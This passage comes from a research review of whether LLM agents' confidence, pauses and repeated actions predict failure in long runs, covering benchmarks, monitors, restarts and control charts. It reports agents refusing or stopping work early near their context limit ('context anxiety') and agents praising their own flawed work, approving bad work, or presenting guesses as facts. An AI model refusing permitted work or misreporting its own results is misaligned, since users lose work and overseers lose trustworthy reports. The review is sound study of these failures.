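| 3 | Switch to headmasters whose student won a Nobel Prize | 60% |
| 4 | Switch again, combining the Nobel Prize and the ambassador | 55% |
| 5 | Read the encyclopedia article on Francis L. Bartels | 85% |
| 6 | Search for Nobel laureates from his school | 90% |
| 7 | Confirm the answer | 95% |

Bartels is the right answer. The first two scores concerned searches that the agent soon abandoned, so they had little to do with the outcome. An operator who stopped every run when confidence fell below 60% would have stopped this one at step 4, just before the agent found Bartels.

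Li and colleagues detected switches in approach by looking for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". They found at least one in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. The correlation between confidence and success was below 0.15 for every model and benchmark before the last switch, and between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it.

Question difficulty alone doesn't explain why AUROC rises after the last switch, even if hard questions cause more switching and make early confidence less useful. The researchers divided GLM-4.7's BrowseComp questions by how often the model solved them. From just before the last switch to five steps after it, AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.74 on hard questions, from 0.54 to 0.82 on medium ones and from 0.57 to 0.77 on easy ones. But five steps after the last switch is closer to the end of the run, so the comparison can't separate the effect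 of settling on a path from that of getting near an answer. An operator also can't know at the time that a switch is the last one.

On TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, confidence was informative much earlier. The table gives the AUROC of stated confidence. The figures for the research tasks are averages over the three benchmarks.

| Model and tasks | 20% of the run | 50% | 70% | End |
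|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7, research | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| GLM-4.7, command line | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, research | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, command line | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, research | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, command line | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

Li and colleagues suggest that this is because commands have lasting effects. An agent can abandon a web search without consequences, but if it creates or changes files, it has to keep the result or undo it. Its early confidence is therefore about work that still matters at the end. Consistent with this, only half of the command-line runs contained a switch, with an average of 2.1 per run. The billing agent changes a database, so it resembles the command-line agents more than the research agents.

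The results on Humanity's Last Exam fit the explanation less well, because switching was even rarer there (37% of runs contained a switch, and the average was 1.3) but early confidence was also weak. The longer runs used to measure progress may have contained more switches than this average. Another possible explanation is that the command-line agents could tell from the start which tasks were hard. Their AUROC was already 0.66 to 0.76 after a fifth of the run and then rose little until the end, as expected if confidence mostly reflected task difficulty.

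### Progress, step count and difficulty

An operator can't apply the halfway results directly, because nobody knows where halfway is until the run is over. At step 20, one agent may be about to answer while another has 60 steps to go.

A run's final length also depends on how well it is going. In *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), one research agent succeeded in 88.7% of the runs that ended within 20 actions and 6.9% of those that took 61 to 100. Harder tasks take longer, and so do agents that get stuck. Since Li and colleagues' runs also added tokens with every step, their results don't separate the effects of context length, step count and difficulty.

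Lin and colleagues tracked confidence by step number instead of progress in their ALFWorld experiments. The agent had at most 50 steps, and at each one it reported its confidence in the current action and in the eventual success of the task. The gaps below are mean confidence minus the actual success rate, in percentage points.

| Measure | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that succeeded | 51% | 32% |
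| Gap for the task, steps 1–10 | −12 | +30 |
| Gap for the task, steps 41–50 | +42 | +83 |
| Gap for the action, early | −23 | −11 |
| Gap for the action, late | −31 | −13 |
| AUROC of confidence in the task | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| AUROC of the step number alone | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The agents became much more overconfident about the task, but the late figures come mostly from runs that fail, as in Lin and colleagues' shorter runs. The gap between confidence and success rate would therefore widen even if no agent changed its confidence. Qwen's figures imply a mean confidence of about 40% early on and at least 42% late, so its confidence may hardly have moved. Llama's rose from about 62% to at least 83%, but this rise may not have happened within individual runs. Llama's AUROC was below 0.5, which means it tended to be more confident in the runs that failed, and those runs last longer.

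Over the same steps, the agents grew more underconfident about their individual actions. Part of this underconfidence comes from a lenient definition of success, which counts any action as right, even a pointless one, if it doesn't take the agent further from its goal. Since the agents were overconfident about the job as a whole, an operator can't use an agent's confidence in its actions to judge its confidence in the job.

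Because ALFWorld labels every step, Lin and colleagues could also locate each run's first mistake. In runs that had one, it came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth for Llama. The agents' average confidence in that action was 86% and 84%, respectively. About 96% of Llama's actions were right, and it was underconfident by 11 points early on, so its confidence in a typical early action was about 85%. Confidence therefore didn't distinguish the first mistake from a normal step. The agents recovered the lost progress in about 60% of these runs but completed the task in no more than 10%, because the detour used up their steps.

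For both models, the step number predicted failure better than the agent's own forecast did. But when Lin and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the short question-answering task they had used with Qwen2.5-32B, its stated confidence ranked its runs better than the step number did. Gemini was more accurate than Qwen but worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.25 compared with 0.13.

Hathidara's *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) shows how much of a signal can come from length. The study measured how well Qwen2.5-7B's confidence predicted success in three simulated environments, then removed whatever the step number and output length could predict. It also trained the model by rewarding confidence that matched the eventual outcome. The figures are AUROCs.

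| Environment | Confidence, untrained | Step number and output length | Untrained, length effects removed | Trained, length effects removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| TextWorld | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.81 |

The untrained model's confidence barely improved predictions of failure based on length alone. After training, confidence did help, but it mostly reflected the task rather than the particular attempt. In a live version of ALFWorld, the trained agent's confidence at the first step predicted which tasks it would fail. Its confidence was worse at predicting which of several attempts at the same task would fail. An operator needs confidence that distinguishes between attempts to detect when a particular run has started to go wrong.

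### Estimates before, during and after coding tasks

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models work on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require changes to about four files on average. A separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success at several points. Before the work began, it saw the task and the existing code. At 25, 50 and 75% of the steps, it saw the run so far. Afterwards, it saw the finished code changes. The table shows the mean estimate, with AUROC in parentheses.

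| Time of the estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| 25% of the run | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| 50% of the run | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| 75% of the run | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

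All three models were heavily overconfident about finished work. Gemini's estimates averaged 77% when 22% of its attempts succeeded.

For every model, the estimate made in advance discriminated better than the one made afterwards, even though it used less information. The differences are small compared with the uncertainty, since each model succeeded on only 22 to 35 tasks. Claude's 0.64, for example, has a 95% interval from 0.49 to 0.78. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the model from how hard the task is. When the task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the agent estimated 45% in advance because it saw a risk of getting a name in the browser's code wrong. The reviewing agent gave 82% after seeing the finished change, which failed.

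The estimates fell during the run, a pattern Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". Claude's dropped from 58% to 17%, which turned overconfidence into underconfidence and reduced ECE from 0.31 to 0.21. The drop happened in successful and failed runs alike, so it would not give an operator a reliable warning of failure. Claude's estimates fell by an average of 46 percentage points in the runs that succeeded and 38 in those that failed.

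Most of these attempts failed, so lowering every estimate brought the average closer to the success rate without distinguishing failed runs from successful ones. Claude's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52 while its calibration improved. Discrimination may get worse as a run continues, but the difference is within the margin of error, and Gemini's AUROC rose.

Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs had a similar effect in GPT. It lowered the estimates by about 11 points for good solutions and 12 for bad ones, so ECE improved from 0.42 to 0.30 but AUROC did not. In Gemini and Claude, the estimates for bad solutions fell further, but these differences were not significant.

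As in the study by Li and colleagues, most halfway estimates were poor at separating success from failure, and overconfidence shrank as the run went on. The two studies' results differed at the end of the run, where AUROC averaged 0.85 for the research agents but was between 0.51 and 0.58 for the coding reviewers.

The kind of task can't be the whole reason, because the command-line agents reached 0.79 to 0.87 at completion. Those agents rated their own work after running commands and seeing the output. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers saw only the finished changes and couldn't run the code. A final confidence rating for the billing agent's work may therefore be more useful if it comes from that agent or from one that can test the result. Nobody has compared these options on the same runs.

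### Repetition and stagnation

An operator can also watch what the agent does. If the billing agent runs the same failed query for the third time, the operator can suspect trouble without knowing how confident the agent is.

Researchers define such repetition in several ways. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counts an action as repetitive if the agent calls the same tool with identical arguments at least three turns in a row. It counts reasoning as stagnant if two consecutive passages share more than 75% of their words. *TIDE* (2026) instead counts loops, in which the agent returns to an earlier state of the environment and then immediately repeats the same cycle. Returning to an earlier state once to try something new does not count as a loop.

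Li and colleagues compared stated confidence with failure risk judged from the agent's behavior on the same runs. A second model, GLM-5.1, read GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs up to a given point and judged the risk of failure from patterns such as repeated failed searches.

| Share of the run | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, outside monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
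| 90% | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| End | 0.93 | 0.81 |

The monitor did better than the agent's own confidence until the agent finished, at which point the agent's confidence did better. This result comes from one model on one benchmark, and the monitor's output may partly reflect how many steps the agent had taken or how hard the question was.

Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Sequence to Structure*, combine behaviour with token probabilities in a method called RUPA. It treats the run as a network of events, in which links connect the current step to earlier ones that it repeats, continues or responds to. The risk at step *t* is

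$$R_t = U_t + 0.7\,G_t + 0.3\,m_t$$

where *U*ₜ is the entropy of the current step, *G*ₜ is a weighted average of the risk at the linked events, and *m*ₜ is an average of past risk that gives recent steps more weight. Repetition has the strongest links, with a strength of 0.95, followed by responses to error messages at 0.85. A link to the previous step has a strength of only 0.35. The weight of a link shrinks by a fifth with each further step back. (*G*ₜ also includes a measure of how far the step has strayed from the original task.) If the billing agent confidently repeats a command that failed, *U*ₜ is low but *G*ₜ is high, so the risk stays high.

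On three agent benchmarks, RUPA had the highest average AUROC for all six models tested, beating the best alternative by 0.01 to 0.05. Its AUROC varied much more between models, from 0.58 for GPT-oss-120B to 0.86 for Gemma 4 31B, where plain entropy already reached 0.81. The network's specific links seem to matter, because replacing them with random ones lowered MiniMax-M2.7's AUROC from 0.72 to 0.68, about as much as removing the network. RUPA also did better than the other methods when given only the beginning of a run.

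Ma and colleagues' other evidence for these signals is weaker. In failed runs, the step with the highest risk score had an average repetition score of 0.98 and a stagnation score of 0.88, out of what appears to be a maximum of 1. They report these averages only for failed runs, and choosing the highest-risk step in each run would favour high values. Repetition is also common in general. *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) reports that an average of 42.6% of the model Kimi's tool calls per task were repetitive on a version of BrowseComp. A simple alarm for repeated actions could therefore go off in a large share of runs.

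Warnings can still come early enough to save some work. In *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026), failed runs that triggered a warning, such as one for a loop, used 47 to 64% of their tokens after the warning, depending on task difficulty. These figures cover only failed runs, so they don't measure false alarms.

An agent may also repeat itself for reasons that have little to do with its judgement. *T1* (2026) describes a training campaign in which 98.3% of attempts to summarize the full history failed because of a mismatch in length limits. The agents kept only a fragment of their history and repeated finished work, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30. If the billing agent starts repeating itself just after compaction, the operator should first check whether the summary still contains the note about closed accounts.

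## Reports from deployed agents

Companies that run agents for customers rarely know which of an agent's steps were right, but they can count how often it stops to ask a question, how often people interrupt it, and how much of its work people keep. A change in one of these counts might be an early sign of falling accuracy or might reflect harder tasks, different users or new software.

### Pauses and interruptions in Claude Code

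Anthropic compared pauses and interruptions across 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. On complex tasks, users interrupted the agent more often than on simple ones, but the agent's requests for clarification rose faster and outnumbered the interruptions.

How often people interrupt an agent also depends on their experience with it. People who had used Claude Code for about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. More experienced users interrupted it in about 9% of turns. They also let the agent act without approval more often, which gave them more reason to step in later, so their higher rate doesn't mean the agent made more mistakes for them.

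Anthropic had Claude sort the pauses and interruptions by cause. These were the most common:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
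| To ask for credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

None of the listed reasons for stopping clearly involves an agent doubting its own work. An agent that lacks a password has to ask for one, however confident it is. The pause rate is therefore a loose measure of abstention, and the interruption rate is a loose measure of error.

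Complexity is also different from context length, since changing one line of code can be simple even after 200,000 tokens. But complex tasks tend to have longer contexts because they take more steps. Suppose an agent pauses in 5% of turns on simple tasks and 10% on complex ones, at every context length. If complex tasks make up 20% of the turns in short contexts and 80% in long ones, the pause rate rises from 6% to 9%, even though length has no effect. Anthropic's comparison is by complexity, so it can't show whether the agent pauses more as its context grows.

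### Substitutes for accuracy

Anthropic reports that the success rate of its own staff's sessions doubled on their hardest tasks between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. However, Claude judged which sessions had succeeded. In an account of building applications with long-running agents, Anthropic describes agents that confidently praised their own mediocre work. At first, even a separate Claude tester found real problems and then talked itself into approving the work. If a judge like this misses the same mistakes late in a session as the agent does, the success rate will look flat even when accuracy has fallen.

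The makers of the coding tool Cursor rely more on what users do. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe a "keep rate", the share of the agent's code changes still in the user's codebase after a fixed time. A language model also reads each user's reply to the agent's work. The work was probably good if the user moves on to the next feature, and probably not if the user pastes in an error report.

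Users sometimes delete correct code or keep faulty code, so the keep rate doesn't measure accuracy directly. But it doesn't depend on the agent's assessment of its own work, and a fall at long context lengths would be useful evidence. Cursor could compare it with the agent's confidence at each length. Heule and Katz don't break the keep rate down by context length, and they don't mention monitoring confidence. They do track tool errors against a normal rate for each tool and model, which can reveal problems without anyone grading the work.

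Anthropic can examine a single request from an agent that another company built on its models, along with the conversation before it, but it can't reliably link requests into a session. It therefore can't connect a doubtful answer in the middle of a run to how the run ended.

### Context anxiety

Several deployed agents have shown a similar change in behaviour near their context limit. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, coined the term "context anxiety" for an unexpected shift in how Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved near its token limit. Anthropic saw the same model wrap up work too early as it approached its own estimate of the limit. Heule and Katz saw an unnamed model begin refusing work as its context window filled, on the grounds that the task seemed too big.

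Compaction didn't solve the problem for Sonnet 4.5, so Anthropic had to clear the whole context and start a new agent with a structured handoff of the work so far and the next steps. The behaviour largely disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets were "dead weight" from then on. Cursor reduced the refusals by changing its prompt.

If these agents could still have done the work they declined, their willingness to continue fell before their accuracy did, much like the refusals in some controlled tests. But none of the companies reports how often the agents stopped early, at what context lengths, or how good their work was just before, so nobody can calculate how much earlier their willingness fell.

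### Measuring the worry

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) is the first systematic study of context anxiety, which it defines as a model's worry that it can't finish a task within its token limit when it has enough tokens. The main test was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the length of the answer is known in advance. Six models solved 30 problems at each of nine sizes, from 2 to 12 disks.

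The researchers used other language models to find statements in the reasoning that the full answer would be too long to write out. Measured against human readers' judgments, these models flagged 21% of the passages without such a statement and missed 20% of those with one. The researchers called a failure "anxiety-driven" if the model gave up and wrote that it lacked room.

| Model | Failures that were anxiety-driven |
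|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% |
| o4-mini | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% |

Sonnet 4.5, the model that made context anxiety well known, rarely failed this way on the puzzle, which may test something else. The puzzle's prompt is short and the worry is about the length of the answer, whereas a deployed agent's context window fills up with files and tool results. The study can show that worry rises with task size, but not that it rises with context length.

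For the same model and number of disks, accuracy was 15 percentage points lower when the worry appeared. Part of this gap follows from how the worry is defined, since an answer that leaves out the moves because there are too many can't be correct. Correct answers with the worry used 54% more tokens than those without it. In a second task, finding the shortest path through a grid, correct answers with the worry were shorter.

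Igbinedion and colleagues attribute the worry to poor estimates of length. Models that expressed the worry overestimated the tokens in their answers by about 24%, and models that didn't underestimated them by 19%. However, the researchers showed the model the finished solution when they asked for the estimate, so they measured how well it counts the tokens in an existing text. This doesn't establish what the model's estimate was at the point when it continued or stopped.

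### Too little space or too little ability

An agent that stops early may have misjudged its remaining space, or it may have correctly detected that its work was getting worse. According to Anthropic, Sonnet 4.5 receives its total token budget at the start of a conversation and an updated count after each tool call, such as 165,000 of 200,000 tokens remaining, so it has little need to guess its remaining space. It can still misjudge how many tokens the rest of the job needs. It may also treat the end of the context window as the end of the run, when the software would compact the context and let it continue.

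The companies' remedies don't show which explanation is right. A reset should help under either one, because it gives the agent more space and also removes the long context that may have been harming its work. Opus 4.5 may have stopped less often because it judged its space better or because it coped better with long contexts. Cursor's new prompt is a better test because it didn't shorten the context, but Heule and Katz don't report whether the agent succeeded at the work it had refused.

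The puzzle can be examined more closely because the number of tokens it requires is known. Each move takes about 25 tokens in Claude's format, and Sonnet 4.5 had a limit of 64,000 tokens.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed for the answer | Sonnet 4.5's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | about 6,400 | 55% |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 25,600 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 102,000 | 2% |

With 12 disks, the answer doesn't fit in the available space, so a Claude model that raised this concern was right, and the study was wrong to count it as anxiety. If the token figures are correct, the 2% accuracy can't be. With 10 disks, the answer fits easily, but Sonnet 4.5 still usually failed. Few of those failures were driven by anxiety, so most were real attempts. A model that declined the 10-disk puzzle for lack of space would have been right to expect failure, even though the answer would have fit.

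A training experiment supports this reading. Igbinedion and colleagues trained the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B on correct solutions whose reasoning contained no such worry. They trained it only on problems with an even number of disks and tested it on problems with an odd number.

| Disks | Worry detected, before and after training | Accuracy, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5%, 2% | 97%, 97% |
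| 5 | 28%, 12% | 77%, 83% |
| 7 | 63%, 34% | 3%, 7% |

After training, the worry the model expressed on seven-disk problems fell by almost half, but its accuracy rose only from one problem in 30 to two. Most of the earlier worry had been about problems the model would have failed anyway. The trained model wrote up to 38,000 tokens of reasoning on problems it got wrong. An operator might prefer the untrained model, which at least showed visible signs of trouble.

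An operator could find out which explanation holds for a deployed agent by copying the run when the agent tries to stop. One copy would continue with the same context, and a fresh agent would take over the work in the other. If both finish the job equally well, the first agent had no good reason to stop. If only the fresh agent finishes it well, the long context had probably damaged the first agent's ability.

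### Calibration in model reports

GPT-4's report included calibration curves, but Hu and colleagues found no calibration figures in the major model reports published since. Their survey covers ten developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Some of the reports give accuracy on short factual questions.

The survey doesn't include newer reports such as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 or OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), so its finding can't be extended to them. A guide to the card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, lists calibration as part of honesty. In *Honesty & Hallucinations*, the term means expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. A model can improve on its predecessor in both respects and still be right only 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence.

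Hu and colleagues want developers to publish calibration curves again, but the billing agent's operator would learn little about long contexts from a single curve based on short questions.

### Incident reviews

No published incident review or operator log appears to record a confidence signal or abstention rate during a long run that later failed. Existing reviews describe what went wrong and sometimes why.

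In April 2026, Anthropic explained why Claude Code had seemed worse to many users over the previous two months. The company traced the complaints to three faults in the software around the model, according to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026). One began on March 26, when Anthropic changed Claude Code to delete older reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Anthropic meant to do this once per session, but a bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, making the agent forgetful and repetitive.

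The agent had less text to work from than it should have had, though an observer could easily mistake the problem for an effect of a long context. Willison mentions user complaints as the sign of trouble, but no change in the agent's confidence.

According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports a larger review of 886 sessions of internal use, which found six recurring kinds of failure. The model sometimes presented guesses as facts and skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort. These are failures of metacognitive calibration in real work, because a well-calibrated model would have checked its guesses or flagged them. To tell whether these failures come before a fall in accuracy, Anthropic would also need to know the context length at which the guessing began and how accurate the model's other work was at that point.

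## Whether the signals work as an early warning

To help the billing agent's operator, an alarm has to go off before the damage is done, work without information about which answers are right, and rarely interrupt a run that is going well. It also has to do better than a limit on the token count, which needs no extra computation or confidence signal.

Most agent software already has such a limit. It usually triggers compaction when the context reaches 90 to 95% of the window, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026). However, *Slipstream* (2026) describes systems that compact much earlier to avoid losing accuracy. The billing agent's context is far below the usual limit, so its operator would have to choose a lower one.

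A step count can warn of failure almost as well as a method that uses token probabilities. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of stopping coding runs that seemed likely to fail, each set to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. A rule based only on the number of steps saved 11.4% of the tokens, and a method that used token probabilities, token counts and repeated steps saved 12.5%. A small language model trained to read the agent's recent actions and their results saved 20.4% without using the agent's confidence.

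### An alarm halfway through the run

Li and colleagues tested the simplest confidence alarm, which predicts failure whenever the agent's stated confidence is below a threshold. Suppose an operator uses a threshold of 80% halfway through 100 research runs:

1. The average failure rate was 62%, so 62 of the runs will fail.
2. The alarm's recall, or the share of failures it catches, was 0.62. It therefore catches about 38 of the 62.
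3. Its precision, or the share of alarms that are right, was 0.68. To catch 38 failures, it has to go off in about 57 runs.
4. About 18 of those runs would have succeeded.

Stopping 57 runs at random would catch about 35 failures, so the agent's confidence adds only three. In return, the operator loses nearly half of the 38 runs that would have succeeded. The same calculation gives these results for the other threshold and for the end of the run:

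| Time and threshold | Alarms | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged | Failures caught at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway, below 80% | 57 | 38 | 18 | 35 |
| Halfway, below 90% | 93 | 60 | 33 | 58 |
| End, below 80% | 30 | 29 | 1 or 2 | 19 |
| End, below 90% | 54 | 47 | 6 | 33 |

These counts are approximate because the inputs are rounded averages over 15 combinations of model and benchmark. If runs failed here at the 69% rate found in the study's calibration analysis, the halfway alarm's precision of 0.68 would be no better than chance.

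The alarm works well at the end of the run, but by then it is too late to save any steps. An operator can still use it to decide which answers to distrust. If an agent has spent four hours changing a database, though, the alarm can only help the operator find damage that has already been done.

### Hard tasks and failing runs

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful alarm either, because the signal may only separate hard tasks from easy ones. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh et al., 2026) gives an example in which an agent solved one programming task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that scores each attempt by its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts, even though it uses no information about the individual attempts. Within each task, its AUROC is 0.50 because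 every attempt gets the same score.

In the benchmark data, more than 99.93% of the comparisons behind the usual AUROC were between different tasks or different models. Among attempts by one model at one task, early monitors had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.55. The signal got stronger later in the run. Under a fixed token budget, stopping runs early was worthwhile only with an AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93 within a task, and choosing which tasks to use tokens on worked better than stopping early.

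Li and colleagues also compare runs on different questions, so even the small advantage over random stopping may reflect differences in question difficulty. A signal of difficulty could help an operator decide, before the migration begins, whether to give the agent the whole job or a smaller part.

Signals from inside the model may also reflect the task's difficulty. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) predicts failure from a model's internal activations as early as the first round of a run, when the agent has had little chance to make a mistake. But its method handles false alarms well. The operator chooses what share of successful runs must pass every check, such as 90%, and the software divides the permitted false alarms among the checks. With five independent, equally strict checks, each would have to let about 98% of the successful runs continue.

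### Reflecting during a run or restarting afterwards

Two published methods act on stated confidence at different times. AUQ, which Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, introduced, acts during the run:

1. At each step the agent proposes an action, states its confidence and explains its doubts. This record stays in its context.
2. If its confidence is below a threshold, the agent doesn't carry out the action. It makes three new proposals that address its doubts.
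3. The software adds up the confidence of the proposals that agree on an action and divides by three. It picks the action with the highest score.
4. If that score is still below the threshold and the agent was working from only its recent steps, it loads the full history and tries again.

Suppose two of the billing agent's three new proposals are to reopen the file, with 80% and 90% confidence, and the third is to copy the record, with 95%. Reopening the file scores 0.57 and copying the record scores 0.32, so the two matching proposals together outscore the single most confident one.

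On the household simulation ALFWorld, AUQ raised the success rate from 63.6% to 74.3%. Sampling several answers without the confidence trigger reached 69.5%, so about half of the gain may come from the extra attempts. The paper reports that AUQ corrected 14.3% of the ordinary agent's failures and lost 3.6% of its successes. These percentages are probably shares of all tasks, because the difference between them is exactly the 10.7-point gain. If they were shares of failures and successes, the gain would be only about 3 points.

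Reflection often raised confidence more in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded, which the paper calls "delusional confirmation". So an operator who sees confidence recover after a reflection can't assume that the agent has fixed the problem.

*BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that waits until the agent has given an answer and a final confidence. If the confidence reaches a threshold, the software accepts the answer. Otherwise the agent tries again, up to ten attempts in all, and if none reaches the threshold, the software returns the answer with the highest confidence. A new attempt can start from scratch, receive a summary of the previous one, or receive the earlier answers with an instruction to find a different one.

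The researchers chose the threshold on a separate set of questions. They took the lowest threshold at which the accepted answers, those above it, were more accurate than answers overall by a fixed proportion. For example, if overall accuracy is 30% and the required improvement is 20%, at least 36% of the accepted answers must be right.

This works even with poor calibration. When the two models tested reported 90 to 94% confidence, each was right at most 53% of the time, but answers below 70% confidence were almost never right. On BrowseComp, rejecting earlier answers raised gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 33.8% to 54.5% with an average of 3.9 attempts, compared with 47.5% for a majority vote over ten attempts. However, telling a model to find a different answer can lower accuracy. On the Chinese version of the benchmark, DeepSeek-V3.1 reached 54.3% with this instruction and 59.2% when it started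 from scratch, perhaps because some of the rejected answers were right.

Li and colleagues compared the two methods using two models and three research benchmarks. They set AUQ's threshold at 80% and BrowseConf's at 90%, and used the version of BrowseConf that rejects earlier answers. For a similar number of steps, including reflection steps, restarting was more accurate in all six cases. This fits their finding that confidence becomes informative only at the end of research runs. The comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from confidence, because restarting also gives the agent several complete attempts.

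Restarting suits research because searching and reading leave nothing to undo. But if the billing agent restarts after four hours, it will find thousands of records already in the new database and may copy them again. An agent that has emailed customers can't take the messages back.

Restarts can still work for agents that change files, if the changes can be undone. When Wang and colleagues' monitor stopped a coding run, a new run began from the original files and could apply the stopped run's edits. The researchers passed on the edits rather than a written summary because summaries tended to commit the new run to the old one's faulty reasoning. With the monitor set to stop 25% of the runs that would have succeeded, this method raised the share of problems solved from 66.6% to 71.8%. Restarting without the edits raised it only to 66.8%. The billing operator could make a restart similarly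 safe by running the migration on a copy of the database.

### When an accurate alarm does harm

An alarm can predict failure well and still make an agent less successful. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, describe the trade-off with three quantities: the failure rate without intervention *p*, the share of failing runs that intervention rescues *r*, and the share of successful runs that it ruins *d*. The change in the success rate is

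$$\Delta = p\,r - (1 - p)\,d$$

so intervention helps only if

$$p > \frac{d}{r + d}$$

The monitor had an AUROC of 0.94 on unseen tasks. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to the context. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, undoing actions lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38%. GLM-4.7's stayed at 70%, so whether undoing actions does harm can depend on the model.

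On the same questions, Qwen-3-8B had a success rate of 57% with no intervention, 51% when the monitor triggered interventions, and 49% when equally frequent interventions came at random steps. Most of the harm therefore came from the interruption itself. Nearly all of the harm occurred in the first two steps, when an agent that already had the right answer abandoned it.

The researchers recommend a trial on 50 to 100 tasks before using an alarm. In one trial on ALFWorld, intervention rescued about 12% of failing runs and ruined about 56% of successful ones. At those rates, intervention could help only if more than 82% of runs would otherwise fail. About 89% did, and in the full test the best method raised success by 2.8 points. If AUQ's figures are shares of all tasks, it rescued about 39% of failures and ruined 6% of successes on the same benchmark, and would help at any failure rate above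 about 13%. The agents also differed, but the comparison suggests that operators should measure what happens after an alarm as carefully as the alarm's accuracy. Lin and colleagues call the relevant quantity the intervention advantage, which depends on whether acting now would change the outcome.

### Alarms that could use a lead

If a model's confidence or abstention changes before its accuracy falls, an operator could detect the change with a baseline, a control chart and planted questions. Researchers have tested versions of these tools on other problems, but using them to warn of failures in long agent contexts is still only a proposal.

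The baseline comes from graded tasks in short contexts, done by the same model with the same prompt and tools. The operator records the average confidence, how much it varies, how often the model abstains and how often it is right.

A control chart then compares later measurements with this baseline. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) describes the usual form, in which the alarm goes off when a measurement is more than *k* standard deviations from the baseline mean. A larger *k* gives fewer false alarms but misses smaller changes. The paper's simulations of groups of agents show that updating the baseline with recent data prevents false alarms from ordinary change but also causes the chart to miss slow drift. Context grows slowly, so the billing operator would need a fixed baseline.

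A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small deviations, so a slow change eventually triggers an alarm. If the observations are independent and the alarm threshold is log γ, the average time to a false alarm is at least γ observations; for γ = 1,000, the threshold is about 6.9. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses CUSUM to decide when a model has reasoned long enough, and *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes it for monitoring deployed models. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) charts calibration itself, but its method requires the true outcomes and was tested on image classification.

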